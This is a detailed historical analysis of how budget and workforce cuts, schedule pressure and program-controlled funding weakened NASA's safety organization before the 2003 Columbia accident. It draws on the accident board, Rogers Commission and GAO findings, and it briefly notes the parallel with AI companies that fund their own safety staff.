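# Budget pressure and NASA's safety organization before the Columbia disaster

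## The accident, the investigation and how the shuttle was run

The space shuttle Columbia broke apart over Texas on the morning of 1 February 2003, sixteen minutes before its scheduled landing, killing all seven people aboard. NASA, the US civil space agency, had lost one shuttle before, Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986 with a crew of seven. The board that investigated the Columbia accident attributed it equally to a piece of insulating foam and to the way NASA ran the shuttle, including its tight budgets, its launch dates and the weak position of its safety staff.

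People who study AI companies cite the Columbia case because an AI company, like NASA, both employs the people who look for dangers and sets how much money, staff and time they get before a launch. The investigators also left an unusually full record of how such an organization works internally, which outsiders rarely see.

### The foam and the wing

The orbiter, the winged craft that carried the crew, rode into space attached to a large external tank of liquid hydrogen and liquid oxygen. About an inch of foam covered the tank to keep the propellants cold and prevent ice from forming. Columbia lifted off from Florida at 10:39 a.m. on 16 January 2003 on a science mission, the 113th shuttle flight. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), a large piece of foam that had been shaped by hand came off the tank 81.7 seconds after launch, near where the orbiter's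 nose was attached. The shuttle was then at about 65,600 feet and moving at almost two and a half times the speed of sound. The foam hit the front edge of the left wing 81.9 seconds after launch.

Panels of reinforced carbon-carbon, a material made from layers of graphite cloth, protected the wing's leading edge from temperatures of up to 3,000 degrees Fahrenheit during reentry. The foam opened a hole at or near the eighth panel. Nobody saw the strike as it happened, but ground staff found it the next day when they reviewed the launch films. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing in orbit, but managers turned them down, and the mission ran its planned sixteen days.

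Columbia entered the upper atmosphere at 8:44 a.m. on 1 February. Air that was probably hotter than 5,000 degrees went in through the hole and melted the wing's aluminum structure from the inside. The first abnormal reading came four and a half minutes into re-entry, but the orbiter stored that data on board instead of transmitting it, so neither the crew nor the controllers knew. Pieces were coming off by the time Columbia crossed the California coast. Controllers lost contact at 8:59:32. Over Texas the damaged wing gave way and the orbiter went out of control at more than 10,000 miles an hour, in conditions that no crew could have survived.

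The physical finding is solid because investigators separately analyzed the aerodynamics, heating, sensor readings, images and debris (searchers recovered about 38 percent of the orbiter), and all five analyses pointed to the same hole in the wing. The organizational finding rests on documents, interviews and judgment, so its reliability depends more on who made the judgments and how.

### The Board and its verdict

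NASA activated the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (the Board) within two hours of losing contact, under a plan it had drawn up after Challenger. The plan reserved seven seats for people in particular posts: three Air Force generals, the admiral in charge of the Naval Safety Center, two civilian aviation safety officials and the director of a NASA center. Sean O'Keefe, NASA's Administrator, or head, made the retired admiral Harold Gehman the chair. Over the next month the Board added five more members:

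- Roger Tetrault, a retired chief executive from heavy engineering
- Sheila Widnall, a professor of aeronautics and former Secretary of the Air Force
- Douglas Osheroff, a Nobel laureate in physics
- John Logsdon, a scholar of space policy
- Sally Ride, a former astronaut who had also sat on the Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into Challenger

The board's original charter came from NASA's accident plan, and the members thought it left them too close to the agency they were investigating. By 18 February they had a new one, which gave them their own staff, budget and records. A week later Gehman asked O'Keefe to take the senior managers of Columbia's last flight off the investigation, and O'Keefe reassigned several people. The board was still not fully independent. One member, Scott Hubbard, ran a NASA center, NASA administered the board's money, and about 400 NASA engineers supported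 its work. These ties seem unlikely to have softened the report, given how harshly it criticizes NASA.

Over nearly seven months, the investigators reviewed more than 30,000 documents and held more than 200 formal interviews. Logsdon, Ride and Hubbard formed a group that dealt only with NASA's history, budget and culture. The staff included Diane Vaughan, a sociologist whose 1996 book on the Challenger launch decision had offered a theory of how NASA goes wrong.

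Witnesses spoke to the Board in confidence and not under oath, because people who have made mistakes, or who know of other people's, are often afraid of dismissal or prosecution. This is probably the right way to find out whether staff felt free to speak. But freedom-of-information law does not cover the statements, so outsiders have to take the Board's reading of them largely on trust.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wrote in *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003), the second part of its report, that NASA's organizational culture "had as much to do with this accident as the foam". It defined culture as the values, norms, beliefs and practices of an institution, and in particular the assumptions that employees bring to their work. Nobody could measure whether culture mattered "as much" as the foam. The Board was rejecting the usual kind of accident finding, in which investigators name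 the broken part and the person nearest to it, and the organization then fixes the part, replaces the person and considers the matter closed.

The Board put the organizational side into one paragraph, which it titled the organizational cause statement. The paragraph begins with history:

- the compromises NASA made to get the shuttle approved
- years of constrained resources
- fluctuating priorities
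- schedule pressures
- the habit of treating an experimental vehicle as an operational one
- the lack of an agreed national vision for human space flight

It then turns to habits inside the program:

- relying on past success where engineers should have tested
- barriers that held back safety information and stifled differences of opinion
- weak management across the different parts of the shuttle
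- an informal chain of command that worked outside the rules

Money was behind the early compromises as well as the constrained resources. *The Accident* (2003), the first part of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's report, covers those compromises. NASA gave up on a fully reusable shuttle after the White House limited it in 1971 to $5 billion over five years. A later ceiling of $5.5 billion pushed it toward solid-fuel boosters, which were cheaper to develop but more expensive to operate. NASA had assumed 50 flights a year to make the shuttle look economical, but it flew nine in 1985, the busiest year.

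The Columbia Accident Investigation Board listed schedule pressure among the accident's organizational causes, and its criticism of calling the shuttle "operational" also concerned schedule. President Reagan declared the shuttle operational in July 1982, after four flights. After Challenger, NASA stopped comparing the shuttle to an airline but, as the Board noted, still planned as if it could have a shuttle ready on or near any date it set.

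The Board covered the safety offices in separate findings, not in its cause statement. It found that the safety chief at headquarters gave policy and advice but did not run the safety work. It also found that the offices supporting the shuttle got most of their money from the program they were meant to check, that this dependence limited what they could oversee and report, and that their roles conflicted. In the cause statement, the Board listed tight budgets and stifled disagreement in the same paragraph but did not say that one produced the other, though it argued for that link elsewhere.

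### Who ran the shuttle

The White House Office of Management and Budget decided how much the president would request for NASA, and Congress then appropriated the money. In most years Congress gave the shuttle slightly less than the request. Members could also add their own projects, known as earmarks, which NASA had to fund out of the same total. During the year, NASA could move money between its programs if the appropriations subcommittees agreed. The shuttle could therefore lose money at the White House, in Congress or inside NASA, and in several years NASA's own leaders asked for or made the cut.

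NASA headquarters in Washington set overall strategy. An associate administrator there was responsible for human space flight, with a deputy for both the shuttle and the International Space Station. The Shuttle Program, which was responsible for the shuttle's cost, schedule, technical requirements and flights, reported to that deputy. Its office was at the Johnson Space Center in Houston, which also housed mission control and trained the astronauts. From 1996 Johnson's managers also had authority over shuttle funding at the other two main centers. The Kennedy Space Center in Florida maintained the orbiters, assembled the vehicle and launched it. The Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama managed the contracts for the main engines, the solid rocket motors and the external tank.

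Most of the people who worked on the shuttle hardware were contractor staff, who made up 15,744 of the 17,462 people in the Shuttle Program in 2002. United Space Alliance, a joint venture of Boeing and Lockheed Martin with more than 10,000 employees, handled day-to-day operations under a contract that began in 1996. Lockheed Martin made the external tanks at a plant near New Orleans.

NASA was a matrix organization, in which people could belong to a center and work for a program at the same time, and lines of authority crossed. The foam, for example, came off a tank that Marshall managed and hit a panel covered by a contract that Johnson managed. The Shuttle Program's integration office should have looked at the vehicle as a whole, but it covered everything except the orbiter. The Board found that responsibility for foam loss moved between the orbiter office and the tank office, and that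 the integration office never held it continuously.

### What a safety office did

NASA's safety organization (its safety, reliability and quality assurance offices) was spread across headquarters, the centers and the Shuttle Program. The Office of Safety and Mission Assurance at headquarters wrote policy and watched for events outside past experience, but left the safety work itself to the centers and programs. Johnson and Marshall each had a central safety organization, while Kennedy had put its safety staff inside the directorate that prepared the shuttle for flight. The manager of the Shuttle Program, who was formally responsible for shuttle safety, had a safety staff of one person and bought further help from the centers.

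Much of the daily work was keeping track of known dangers. Hazard reports described conditions that threatened the vehicle, and managers used them to weigh the risk and justify flying. The Critical Items List held 4,222 entries in its most serious class, where a failure would mean the loss of the orbiter and crew. NASA had granted waivers for 3,233 of these because it could not redesign or replace the parts. More than a third of the waivers had not been reviewed in ten years. Another database recorded hardware that did not meet its requirements, but safety managers complained that it was slow and awkward to use.

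The safety staff also included government inspectors on the shop floor at Kennedy, who checked contractors' work at set points and could reject it. A rejection put the fault on record. From October 2000 through March 2003 the inspectors carried out 141,127 inspections that could have ended in a rejection, and recorded 20. The Board called that rate statistically improbable, and the technicians and inspectors it interviewed did not believe it. Many witnesses said that quality managers discouraged rejections and told inspectors to help the contractor fix the problem instead. This is direct evidence of managers keeping objections off the record. It does not directly concern the foam, though, and the Board put it in a chapter of observations that might be unrelated to the accident.

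Before every launch, managers held the Flight Readiness Review, a formal meeting at which they accepted the remaining risks and certified the flight. Engineers' analyses went up through the projects and the program, and each level shortened them for the next. The safety offices briefed the safety chief at headquarters beforehand in their own meeting, the Pre-launch Assessment Review. Every responsible party signed the certificate, including the safety chief's office.

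The Board thought the safety official's signature was much weaker than a veto. The head of Johnson's shuttle safety division ran the safety meeting on behalf of headquarters and also advised the Shuttle Program on safety, so he had to independently assess work that was partly his own. The Shuttle Program did not recognize the safety meeting as a requirement. Worse, the safety offices could not do detailed analysis independently. An official with doubts could sign anyway or try to win an argument in committee against people who nearly always had more information and more analysts. During Columbia's last flight, safety staff in the groups that discussed the foam strike were, in the Board's words, "largely silent".

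### Organizational backing, and three questions

Such an official lacked organizational backing, meaning the money, staff, rank and authority that an organization gives a person who raises a safety concern. Someone who suspected that foam could break a wing panel needed money for a test, engineers to run it, a seat in the meeting where managers would hear the result, and the power to delay the next launch until they had heard it. NASA never ran that test before the accident. The Board ran it afterward and remarked that in a strong safety culture, NASA's own safety experts would have had the authority to do so.

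Three claims need separate evidence: that NASA faced budget cuts and schedule pressure, that these took this backing away, and that engineers learned to keep quiet as a result.

1. Did the resources fall? Budgets and headcounts can answer this, as long as one allows for inflation and separates safety staff from everybody else.
2. Did staff notice, and did they take the cuts as a message about what NASA wanted? The Board thought it obvious that employees notice downsizing, and that weekend work to meet a deadline tells them the schedule matters. That is plausible, but it is an inference, and letters, surveys and interviews from the time would be better evidence.
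3. Did it change what they said? This is much the hardest to show. An engineer who said nothing about the foam may have been afraid, or too junior to be in the meeting, or may simply have believed, as the dominant view at NASA had it, that foam was a maintenance problem. To credit the silence to money or dates, one needs a person who had the worry, held it back, and did so for that reason.

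## 1986 to 1990: a new safety office that depended on the programs for money

Most of the Board's 2003 complaints about NASA's safety offices were old. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, or Rogers Commission, had made many of them in June 1986. After many hours of testimony, its members realized that no witness had mentioned NASA's safety staff, either as approving the launch or objecting to it. They called their chapter on the subject "The Silent Safety Program".

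Challenger broke up because hot gas escaped through a joint in one of its solid rocket boosters, past the rubber seals known as O-rings. Arnold Aldrich, the manager of the Shuttle Program, told the Commission about five failures of communication or organization that affected the launch decision. The Commission traced four of them to the safety program:

- NASA had no clear set of rules for reporting problems. A rule change in 1983 had ended the centers' duty to report most flight safety problems and trends to the Shuttle Program. Johnson's own director of safety had proposed the change, to streamline a system he thought unproductive now that the shuttle was operational.
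- Nobody analyzed trends. The type of joint that failed had shown O-ring trouble once in the first nine flights, and then on more than half of the flights from the tenth to the twenty-fifth, Challenger's last. Wiley Bunn, who directed reliability and quality assurance at Marshall, said that his people had the data but had never put it together properly.
- The paperwork misstated the danger. From 1982 NASA had classed the joint as one whose failure could destroy the shuttle, with no backup to rely on. Most problem reports still listed it as having a backup, and one tracking system had it wrong five weeks after the accident.
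- Safety staff took no part in the critical discussions. Nobody thought to invite them to the teleconference between Marshall and the booster's manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, on the evening before the launch.

The safety failures the Commission documented were mostly failures of capacity and access, and none involved an engineer who was afraid to voice a worry. Marshall's safety staff had not seen the pattern in their own data, and nobody asked for their view the night before the launch. The Commission thought a working safety organization might have prevented the accident, which is plausible.

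Few people worked on shuttle safety before the Challenger accident. NASA's Chief Engineer, who had overall responsibility for safety, had a staff of 20, of whom one spent a quarter of their time on the shuttle's reliability and quality and another spent a tenth. At Marshall, the safety workforce shrank while the number of flights rose. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wrote of budget cuts in its summary of this period, but the Rogers Commission's chapter on safety attributes the reductions to NASA's apparent belief that "routine" shuttle flights needed less safety work. The reductions are therefore good evidence that NASA lost safety capacity, but weaker evidence that a shortage of money was the cause.

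### Earlier attempts

NASA had tried separate safety offices before. In the early 1960s, the human space flight program paid for an Office of Reliability and Quality Assurance, which had disappeared from the organization charts by 1963. After a fire killed three astronauts in an Apollo capsule on the ground in January 1967, Congress created the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, a group of up to nine senior advisers, up to four of them from NASA. Congress also required safety offices at headquarters and the centers, though the Board noted that their funding remained tied to the programs they were supposed to oversee. The panel could only advise, and it came to focus on broad management questions. The Rogers Commission found no sign that it had ever looked at the details of the booster joint. NASA had set up a separate panel on crew safety in 1974, but it had lapsed by 1981 because NASA wanted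 it only for the shuttle's development and test flights.

### What NASA adopted after Challenger

In its fourth recommendation, the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident asked for a new safety office and specified four things about it. NASA created the office in July 1986 but only partly followed the specifications.

| The Commission asked for | What NASA did |
|---|---|
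| An associate administrator in charge, reporting directly to the NASA Administrator | Created the post and hired George Rodney from Martin Marietta, an aerospace company |
| Direct authority over safety work throughout the agency | Gave the office policy, reviews and audits, but had the centers' safety directors report to the center directors |
| Enough staff for adequate oversight | Planned to increase its civil service safety staff by about 24 percent in 1987 and 35 percent in 1988 |
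| Independence from NASA's other functions and programs | Separated the headquarters office from the programs, but left the centers' safety offices dependent on them for most of their money |

The changes were still substantial. NASA reported that it had abolished the Chief Engineer's office and moved the relevant staff to Rodney's office. At Marshall and Kennedy, it removed reliability and quality assurance from the engineering organizations. It also put astronauts in several senior safety posts and was setting up a channel for employees and contractors to take concerns to an independent agent if the normal route failed.

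The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal agencies for Congress, was satisfied at first. Its report *Space Shuttle Accident* (1987) found that NASA had addressed or was addressing the intent of all 39 of the Commission's recommendations. That was a fair reading of the organization charts, but they did not show who paid for the safety staff.

### The 1990 audit

GAO examined NASA's safety funding between October 1989 and May 1990 for its report *Space Program Safety* (1990). It read NASA's internal documents, gathered information on all nine space centers, and interviewed officials at Marshall, Johnson and the Goddard Space Flight Center in Maryland. NASA planned to spend more than $500 million on safety and quality that year, most of which would go to the main contractors for checking their own products. The centers' safety offices had about $124 million, and more than 90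 percent of that came from the projects they were supposed to check or from the headquarters offices that supervised those projects.

At Marshall, for example, the safety office had $13.4 million. Only $1.1 million came from the new safety office at headquarters, which had earmarked it for particular tasks. GAO concluded that the centers' safety offices were "not entirely independent".

GAO also reported that it had found no case in which this arrangement had made the safety offices less effective, but it described one that came close. Johnson officials said the space station project office had significantly underfunded safety work and then refused a request for more money. Johnson kept what its officials called a "minimal" program going with general funds from the headquarters Office of Space Flight, but headquarters was increasingly earmarking those funds for other uses. GAO evidently did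 not count this as lost effectiveness, perhaps because Johnson had found another source of money. Even so, the project office had underfunded the staff who checked its work, and nobody in the safety organization could overrule it.

In its 1990 audit, GAO found that the new safety organization's structure seemed adequate but that its funding compromised its independence, though any harm was still potential. The Board later made the audit sound harsher by quoting GAO as concluding that NASA "did not have an independent and effective safety organization". GAO had used those words to summarize what the Rogers Commission said about NASA as it was before Challenger.

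The safety managers were more worried. Johnson's safety director wrote to headquarters in July 1989 that "he who controls the funds also determines the content of the activity", and told the auditors that NASA had funded safety the same way before Challenger. His counterpart at Kennedy wrote in October that independent evaluation was in jeopardy when critical funding did not arrive, and asked for a rule that nobody could delete safety money without the headquarters safety office's consent. Marshall's center director had also asked for central funding, which every center but Goddard favored, according to Johnson's safety director. Goddard's safety managers said they had never had a funding problem and did not feel less independent.

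These memos show that safety managers saw the programs' control of money as a threat to their work and complained about it openly. The managers had an obvious interest in getting the protected budget they asked for. But the memos were written at the time and sent to superiors, so they are better evidence than anything people recalled after Columbia.

### How a program bought safety

NASA's centers employed the safety staff, and each program paid for the safety work it wanted. The Board described this as programs "buying" safety services, and thought it made safety staff depend for their livelihoods on the programs they oversaw. The terms differed by center. At Marshall, the safety office negotiated the amount with each project. Goddard's projects paid for some work directly and also paid a percentage of their budgets toward general safety work, depending on how many civil servants they had.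 At Johnson, safety managers could not spend one project's money on another's problems, so they could not easily move people to work on new dangers.

Most of the money paid for contractor staff, whose jobs are easier to cut than those of civil servants. A 2001 audit by NASA's Inspector General, republished by SpaceNews (2001), reported that the parts of the Shuttle Program responsible for the orbiter, tank and engines sent $16 million to Johnson's safety office, including $3 million for the center's general safety work. The program's business office could not produce documents to support the $16 million figure. The division that covered the shuttle had 22 civil servants and 120 contractor staff.

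In a hypothetical example, a program is $5 million over budget on a new valve. The center's safety office has quoted the program manager $6 million for the coming year: $4.5 million for required inspections and records, and $1.5 million for ten contract analysts, at $150,000 each, to independently redo the manufacturer's calculations. The manager can't skip the inspections, and taking money from the valve would delay the launch. The analysts' work has no deadline, and the manufacturer has already done the calculations once, so the manager pays for three analysts instead of ten and saves $1.05 million.

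The safety office has seven people it cannot pay. It can't move them to another project unless that project agrees to buy their time, so the contractor lets them go. The three who remain have time to read the manufacturer's report but not to redo the work. One of them might still notice something odd about the valve, and checking it might delay the launch by a month. The head of the safety office would then have to raise it with the manager who decides next year's order, and therefore how many of the office's staff keep their jobs.

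The first effect, fewer calculations, follows directly from the cut. The second, that the head of the office might soften the message, depends on the people involved. A good manager might welcome the warning, and a stubborn safety chief might give it regardless. The pressure can exist without anyone making a threat. GAO could count dollars, but an auditor would have difficulty finding this pressure because there would be no record of questions the safety office never asked.

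### The argument over central funding

GAO recommended that NASA put the safety budget in the headquarters safety office and fund safety work independently of the programs. NASA refused. It argued that project managers were responsible for everything about their projects, including safety, and might leave safety to headquarters if headquarters paid for it. It also said that having to defend their budgets every year forced the safety offices to set priorities, which it called "a very healthy process", and that headquarters would need many more staff to administer the money.

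The third reason was weak because, as GAO pointed out, the $124 million was small beside NASA's $12.3 billion research and development budget, and the centers' safety staff already spent time on several budget reviews a year. On the second, GAO agreed that somebody had to weigh safety oversight against a project's other needs, but wanted that done at the top of the agency and not in the project office. With central funding, the program manager in the invented example could not have cut the analysts' funding, but headquarters and Congress still could have. It would have protected safety staff from one manager's overrun but not from a general shortage.

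NASA's first reason deserves more weight because a National Research Council committee with no stake in the budget had made a similar point. The council, which advises the government on science and engineering, had audited NASA's risk reviews after Challenger. In its January 1988 report, the committee insisted that the managers who run the shuttle must also manage its risks, since only they can change the design or the schedule. Safety offices could only assess the risks and check that others had done the work of making the shuttle safe.

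That is a good argument against giving safety to a separate office, but it doesn't settle who should pay the reviewers. The same committee wanted hardware and software to be approved by people outside the Shuttle Program. Its full report, from the National Academies, describes how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved commercial aircraft. Some of the reviewers worked for the manufacturer but answered to the FAA for their reviews. The committee thought this gave the FAA both independent approval and engineers who knew the aircraft. If that is right, the organization under review can pay the reviewers, as long as someone else holds the authority. NASA's center safety offices had no separate funding and little authority.

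### The software reviews

Johnson told the 1988 committee that the center's safety office had too few people to do much independent review of the shuttle's flight software. In the early 1990s another National Research Council committee studied the software in detail. National Academies' *Organizational Issues*, a chapter of the resulting study, reports that the headquarters safety office had no authority to enforce policies on software safety, even if it had written them. The centers' safety offices lacked the people and the power to make contractors hand over the information they needed, and relied on staying on good terms with the contractors. The committee wrote that NASA had "relegated" the safety offices to an advisory role, against the spirit of what the Rogers Commission had recommended.

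Some headquarters safety staff were not on the normal distribution list for software problems. More than one told the committee they were grateful to be invited to its meetings, because they could find out there what was going on in the software program.

The committee also wrote that the headquarters office funded the centers' safety work, but this does not fit GAO's dollar amounts for Marshall, which are better evidence. The committee may have been describing the formal relationship between the office and the centers.

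The software was very good. The 1988 committee reported that in about half a million lines of flight code, NASA typically found only one error after the final inspection before delivery. IBM, which wrote the main software, had a second in-house group check it. So a weak safety office did not always mean poor work, at least where the developers were careful and had the means to test what they built. The later committee still thought NASA was taking avoidable risks. It noted that NASA and Congress were pressing hard for savings in the Shuttle Program, and that oversight is often among the first things cut when money is short.

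## 1991 to 2002: the shuttle's budget and workforce shrink

NASA set its first savings target for the shuttle in January 1991, less than three years after flights resumed. The shuttle office wanted to cut its recurring costs by 3 percent in each of the next two years. By August NASA had extended the target to 15 percent over five years, and in May 1992 its leaders asked for additional cuts of about 8 percent per year from 1994, according to GAO (1995). The first target stemmed from a view that NASA had overreacted to the Rogers Commission and built a bloated safety program.

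### NASA's budget and the shuttle's

Before adjusting for inflation, NASA's budget changed little, from $14.31 billion in 1993 to $13.6 billion in 2000 and $14.87 billion in 2002. (These are US budget years, which begin the October before.) But prices rose, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board calculated that NASA lost 13 percent of its purchasing power. Over the same period, federal spending on civilian programs that Congress funds annually grew by 40 percent after inflation. Gehman told senators that earmarks also made NASA's budget look bigger than it was, Cowing reported in *NASA Responds to the Columbia Accident Report* (2003).

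In 1990 a White House committee led by Norman Augustine, an aerospace executive, warned that NASA was already "trying to do too much". The committee thought NASA's budget needed to grow by about 10 percent a year after inflation, which would have taken it above $40 billion by 2000. NASA got about a third of that but kept its programs. It continued to develop the space station, send out robotic missions and fly the shuttle, and in 1994 it took on a new launch vehicle.

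The shuttle was NASA's most expensive program, and its budget fell even in cash.

| | 1993 | 1997 | 2002 | Change, 1993 to 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle budget, cash | $4.05 billion | $2.96 billion | $3.27 billion | −19% |
| Shuttle budget, 2002 dollars | $4.83 billion | $3.24 billion | $3.27 billion | −32% |
| Total shuttle workforce | 30,091 | 19,476 | 17,462 | −42% |
| NASA civil servants on the shuttle | 3,781 | 2,195 | 1,718 | −55% |
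| Shuttle staff at headquarters | 120 | 20 | 12 | −90% |

The budgets are the amounts NASA allocated to the shuttle each year, and the second row adjusts them for inflation, using the rate implied by NASA's agency-wide figures. Nearly all of the real decline had happened by 1997. After that, the White House and NASA headquarters kept the budget roughly level, partly by putting off upgrades and repairs.

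### Why the shuttle took the cuts

NASA had few places to find savings outside the shuttle program. When headquarters tried to close one of the three human space flight centers or move work between them, the centers, their contractors and their members of Congress resisted. Then in 1994 the White House Office of Management and Budget insisted that NASA pay for any cost overrun on the space station out of its human space flight money, instead of spreading it across the agency. The shuttle was the only other large program in that part of the budget, so underestimating the station's cost now put the shuttle's funding at risk.

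Human space flight's share of NASA's budget also fell, from 48 percent in 1991 to 38 percent in 1999. In their statement on the 2001 budget, which SpaceRef republished, NASA's leaders advertised a rise in the share for science and technology from 31 to 42 percent over ten years.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board listed the sums that left the shuttle's budget after the president had sent the request to Congress. The main ones were:

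- **1997:** NASA moved $190 million to the station, about 6 percent of what Congress had given the shuttle.
- **1998:** Congress moved $50 million to the station at NASA's request, and NASA moved another $15 million.
- **1999:** NASA put off two shuttle flights and gave the station the $32 million this saved. Congress cut a further $31 million, again at NASA's request, to pay for other needs.
- **2000:** NASA moved $15.3 million to the station.
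- **2001:** Congress took $40 million for a Mars program, at NASA's request.

The station received about $300 million of this over four years, or roughly 2.5 percent of the shuttle's funding in that time. The Board was fair to write that NASA had "repeatedly raided" the shuttle's budget, but the transfers came after the steepest cuts and explain little of the overall fall. The 1994 rule may have done more harm earlier, when officials were deciding how much to request for the shuttle, because a lower request would not appear in a list of transfers.

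At a U.S. House hearing, one speaker complained that NASA had announced a $200 million transfer, apparently the one that ended up at $190 million, after testifying for three years that cuts to the shuttle would jeopardize safety. The speaker also blamed NASA's budgeting for the loss of 890 shuttle jobs.

Flying the shuttle less often would have saved little unless NASA also cut jobs. In 1995 NASA put the average cost of a flight at $336 million. But GAO reported that the National Academy of Public Administration, which reviews how government agencies are run, had estimated in December 1994 that canceling one flight in a single year would save only about $50 million. Most of the cost was a workforce that NASA had to keep whether or not the shuttle flew. Cutting one flight from every year's schedule would save $90 million to $100 million annually, because NASA could then employ fewer people.

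### The 40 percent figure

The Board's best-known budget figure is the shuttle's loss of about 40 percent of its purchasing power over a decade. The loss from 1993 to 2002, calculated from the Board's own tables, was smaller, at about 32 percent. NASA's 1993 budget of $14.31 billion was worth $17.06 billion in 2002 dollars, so prices rose by about 19 percent. At that rate, the shuttle's $4.05 billion in 1993 was worth $4.83 billion in 2002 dollars, compared with the $3.27 billion it received in 2002.

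The Board gave the 40 percent figure alongside a comparison of the president's requests for 1993 and 2003, which fell by 22 percent before adjusting for inflation. A 40 percent real loss would require inflation of about 2.6 percent a year. NASA's agency-wide figures imply about 2 percent a year, which would make the real loss around 36 percent.

The most likely explanation is that the 40 percent drop was measured from an earlier year. The Board's chart of the shuttle's purchasing power, which came from NASA's Office of Space Flight, begins in 1991. A 40 percent drop by 2002 implies a 1991 budget of about $5.45 billion in 2002 dollars, which is plausible because NASA was already cutting costs before 1993. The figure was also in use before the accident. In September 2001, a decade after 1991, William Readdy, a senior NASA official, told senators that the shuttle team's success despite "a 40-percent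 reduction in budget purchasing power" was remarkable, according to the hearing record, the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation's *Shuttle Safety* (2004). However, the Board did not name the price index behind its chart, so the 1991 base year is an inference.

If the shuttle's 40 percent budget decline was measured from 1991, the Board was wrong to compare it with NASA's 13 percent decline, which was measured from 1993. From 1993, the shuttle's budget still fell far more than the agency's, by 32 percent compared with 13 percent.

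Some of the 32 percent may not have been a real cut. GAO noted that in 1995 NASA moved about $243 million in costs from the shuttle operations budget to elsewhere in its accounts. The Board did not say whether its table allowed for this. If it did not, the loss since 1993 was closer to 28 percent. Congress also canceled a new solid rocket motor in 1994, which accounted for most of a $417 million reduction that year. The cancellation was a real cut to the program, but it did not reduce the number of people preparing the existing shuttles for flight.

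### More than 12,000 jobs

The Board wrote that the shuttle workforce fell by more than 40 percent. In its table, contractor jobs fell by 40 percent and civil service jobs by 55 percent. The number of civil servants on the program fell from 1,373 to 615 at Kennedy and from 874 to 337 at Marshall.

Shuttle staff at headquarters fell partly because NASA decided in 1996 to move management of the program to Johnson, but headquarters had already lost half of its shuttle staff by 1994. The program's civil service staff at Johnson also fell, from 1,330 to 738. The Board's table does not count safety staff separately, so it cannot show whether they were cut proportionally more or less than other staff.

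The Board wrote that between 1991 and 1994 contractor staff fell from 28,394 to 22,387 and NASA staff from 4,031 to 2,959, but its table lists the two lower numbers under 1995. According to the table, the shuttle program lost about 4,900 jobs between 1991 and 1994, not the roughly 7,100 that the text implies. The reviews that approved of the cuts date from 1994, when NASA had cut fewer jobs than the Board's text implies.

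The other mismatch is in the size of a cut proposed in February 1995, when an internal NASA review concluded that the shuttle could lose another 5,900 people without compromising safety. The Board called this "just under 13 percent of the total", but it was nearly a quarter of the 25,346 people in the table for 1995. NASA went ahead, and by 1997 the workforce had fallen by 5,870. The review teams had made more than 500 recommendations and told GAO that none had a significant effect on safety on its own. That doesn't establish whether it was safe for NASA to adopt many of them at once, with fewer people left to notice problems.

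### The case for the cuts

Most of those who examined the early cuts considered them good management. The National Academy of Public Administration found in 1994 that the savings had come mainly from efficiencies and consolidation and did "not significantly impact basic program content or capabilities". That July, the General Research Corporation, a consultancy working for NASA, called the cuts a healthy "tightening up" and found no case in which they had compromised safety.

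GAO gave examples of the savings:

- The company that made the external tank cut 300 of 2,328 jobs after NASA froze the tank's design, since it no longer had to process a stream of design changes.
- Johnson automated a library of software tapes that staff had been fetching by hand.
- The main contractor at Kennedy shed 1,421 people, of whom only about 19 percent did hands-on work. It also dropped reviews of paperwork that it judged added nothing to safety or reliability.

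Overtime at that contractor fell from 9 percent in September 1992 to 3 percent in January 1995, which suggests that the remaining staff were not struggling. Before Challenger, it had been at least 20 percent. NASA's safety office also looked at 18 indirect measures of how well the shuttle was running and found no harmful trend in any of them.

GAO also described a safety objection that stopped a proposed cut. NASA had asked the tank's manufacturer to propose dropping nearly all the X-ray inspections it did on welds before pressure-testing the tank, which would have saved about $3 million. The manufacturer thought it could safely drop 92 percent of them. NASA engineers disagreed, because a flaw that the other checks missed could make the tank leak or burst in flight. The board that controlled changes to the tank sided with the engineers and kept the inspections.

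The shuttle's operating costs fell by 8.5 percent between 1992 and 1994, or 12.3 percent after inflation, with the same number of flights. NASA reported a larger reduction, 22 percent from 1992 to 1995, by comparing its new budgets with an earlier forecast of rising costs. It also saved $458 million by giving up almost all of the reserves it had planned for unexpected problems. Its 1995 budget included only $17 million for reserves, less than 1 percent of the shuttle's operating money. Safety measures still looked good, but the manager in charge of the shuttle's resources acknowledged that flights might have to wait if there was no money to fix a problem quickly.

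General Research applied the phrase "tightening up" only to the cuts through 1993, when the shuttle still had about 30,000 workers. The company also warned that budgets were changing too often and too fast for anyone to assess the risks, and that the program needed time to absorb the changes before it made more. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel said in March 1994 that it saw no harm so far, but that further cuts on the same scale would be more likely to affect safety. Three months later the director of Kennedy Space Center wrote that the center could not make the planned savings and still support the planned number of flights.

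GAO thought NASA had adequately considered safety up to then, but noted that nobody could measure the shuttle's safety directly. NASA therefore had no good way to know how much more it could safely cut. I find it hard to fault the decisions of the early 1990s given the evidence available at the time.

### Goldin's reasons

Daniel Goldin, a former aerospace executive, was NASA's Administrator from April 1992 to November 2001. Shuttle cuts had begun before he arrived, but he pushed them much further. His slogan, "faster, better, cheaper", began as an approach to robotic missions. NASA launched these far more often after 1992, though two Mars missions failed embarrassingly in 1999. Goldin applied the same thinking to the whole agency, which many people considered bloated.

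He wanted NASA's engineers to explore, and he thought the shuttle's repetitive missions were taking up people who could finish the station and start work on sending humans to Mars. He also took from the management theorist W. Edwards Deming the idea that the people doing a job should be responsible for its quality, and that separate checks on them were unnecessary and sometimes counterproductive.

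In The Christian Science Monitor's *A harsh critique of NASA's culture*, Howard McCurdy, a space policy specialist at American University, gave another reason for the cuts. Goldin needed a safer and cheaper replacement for the shuttle, and with a flat budget he could pay for it only by cutting the cost of shuttle flights by 30 to 40 percent. McCurdy thought this raised the short-term risk of failure in order to reduce the long-term risk. That trade was defensible as long as the replacement arrived, but in 2001 NASA abandoned its main attempt to build one.

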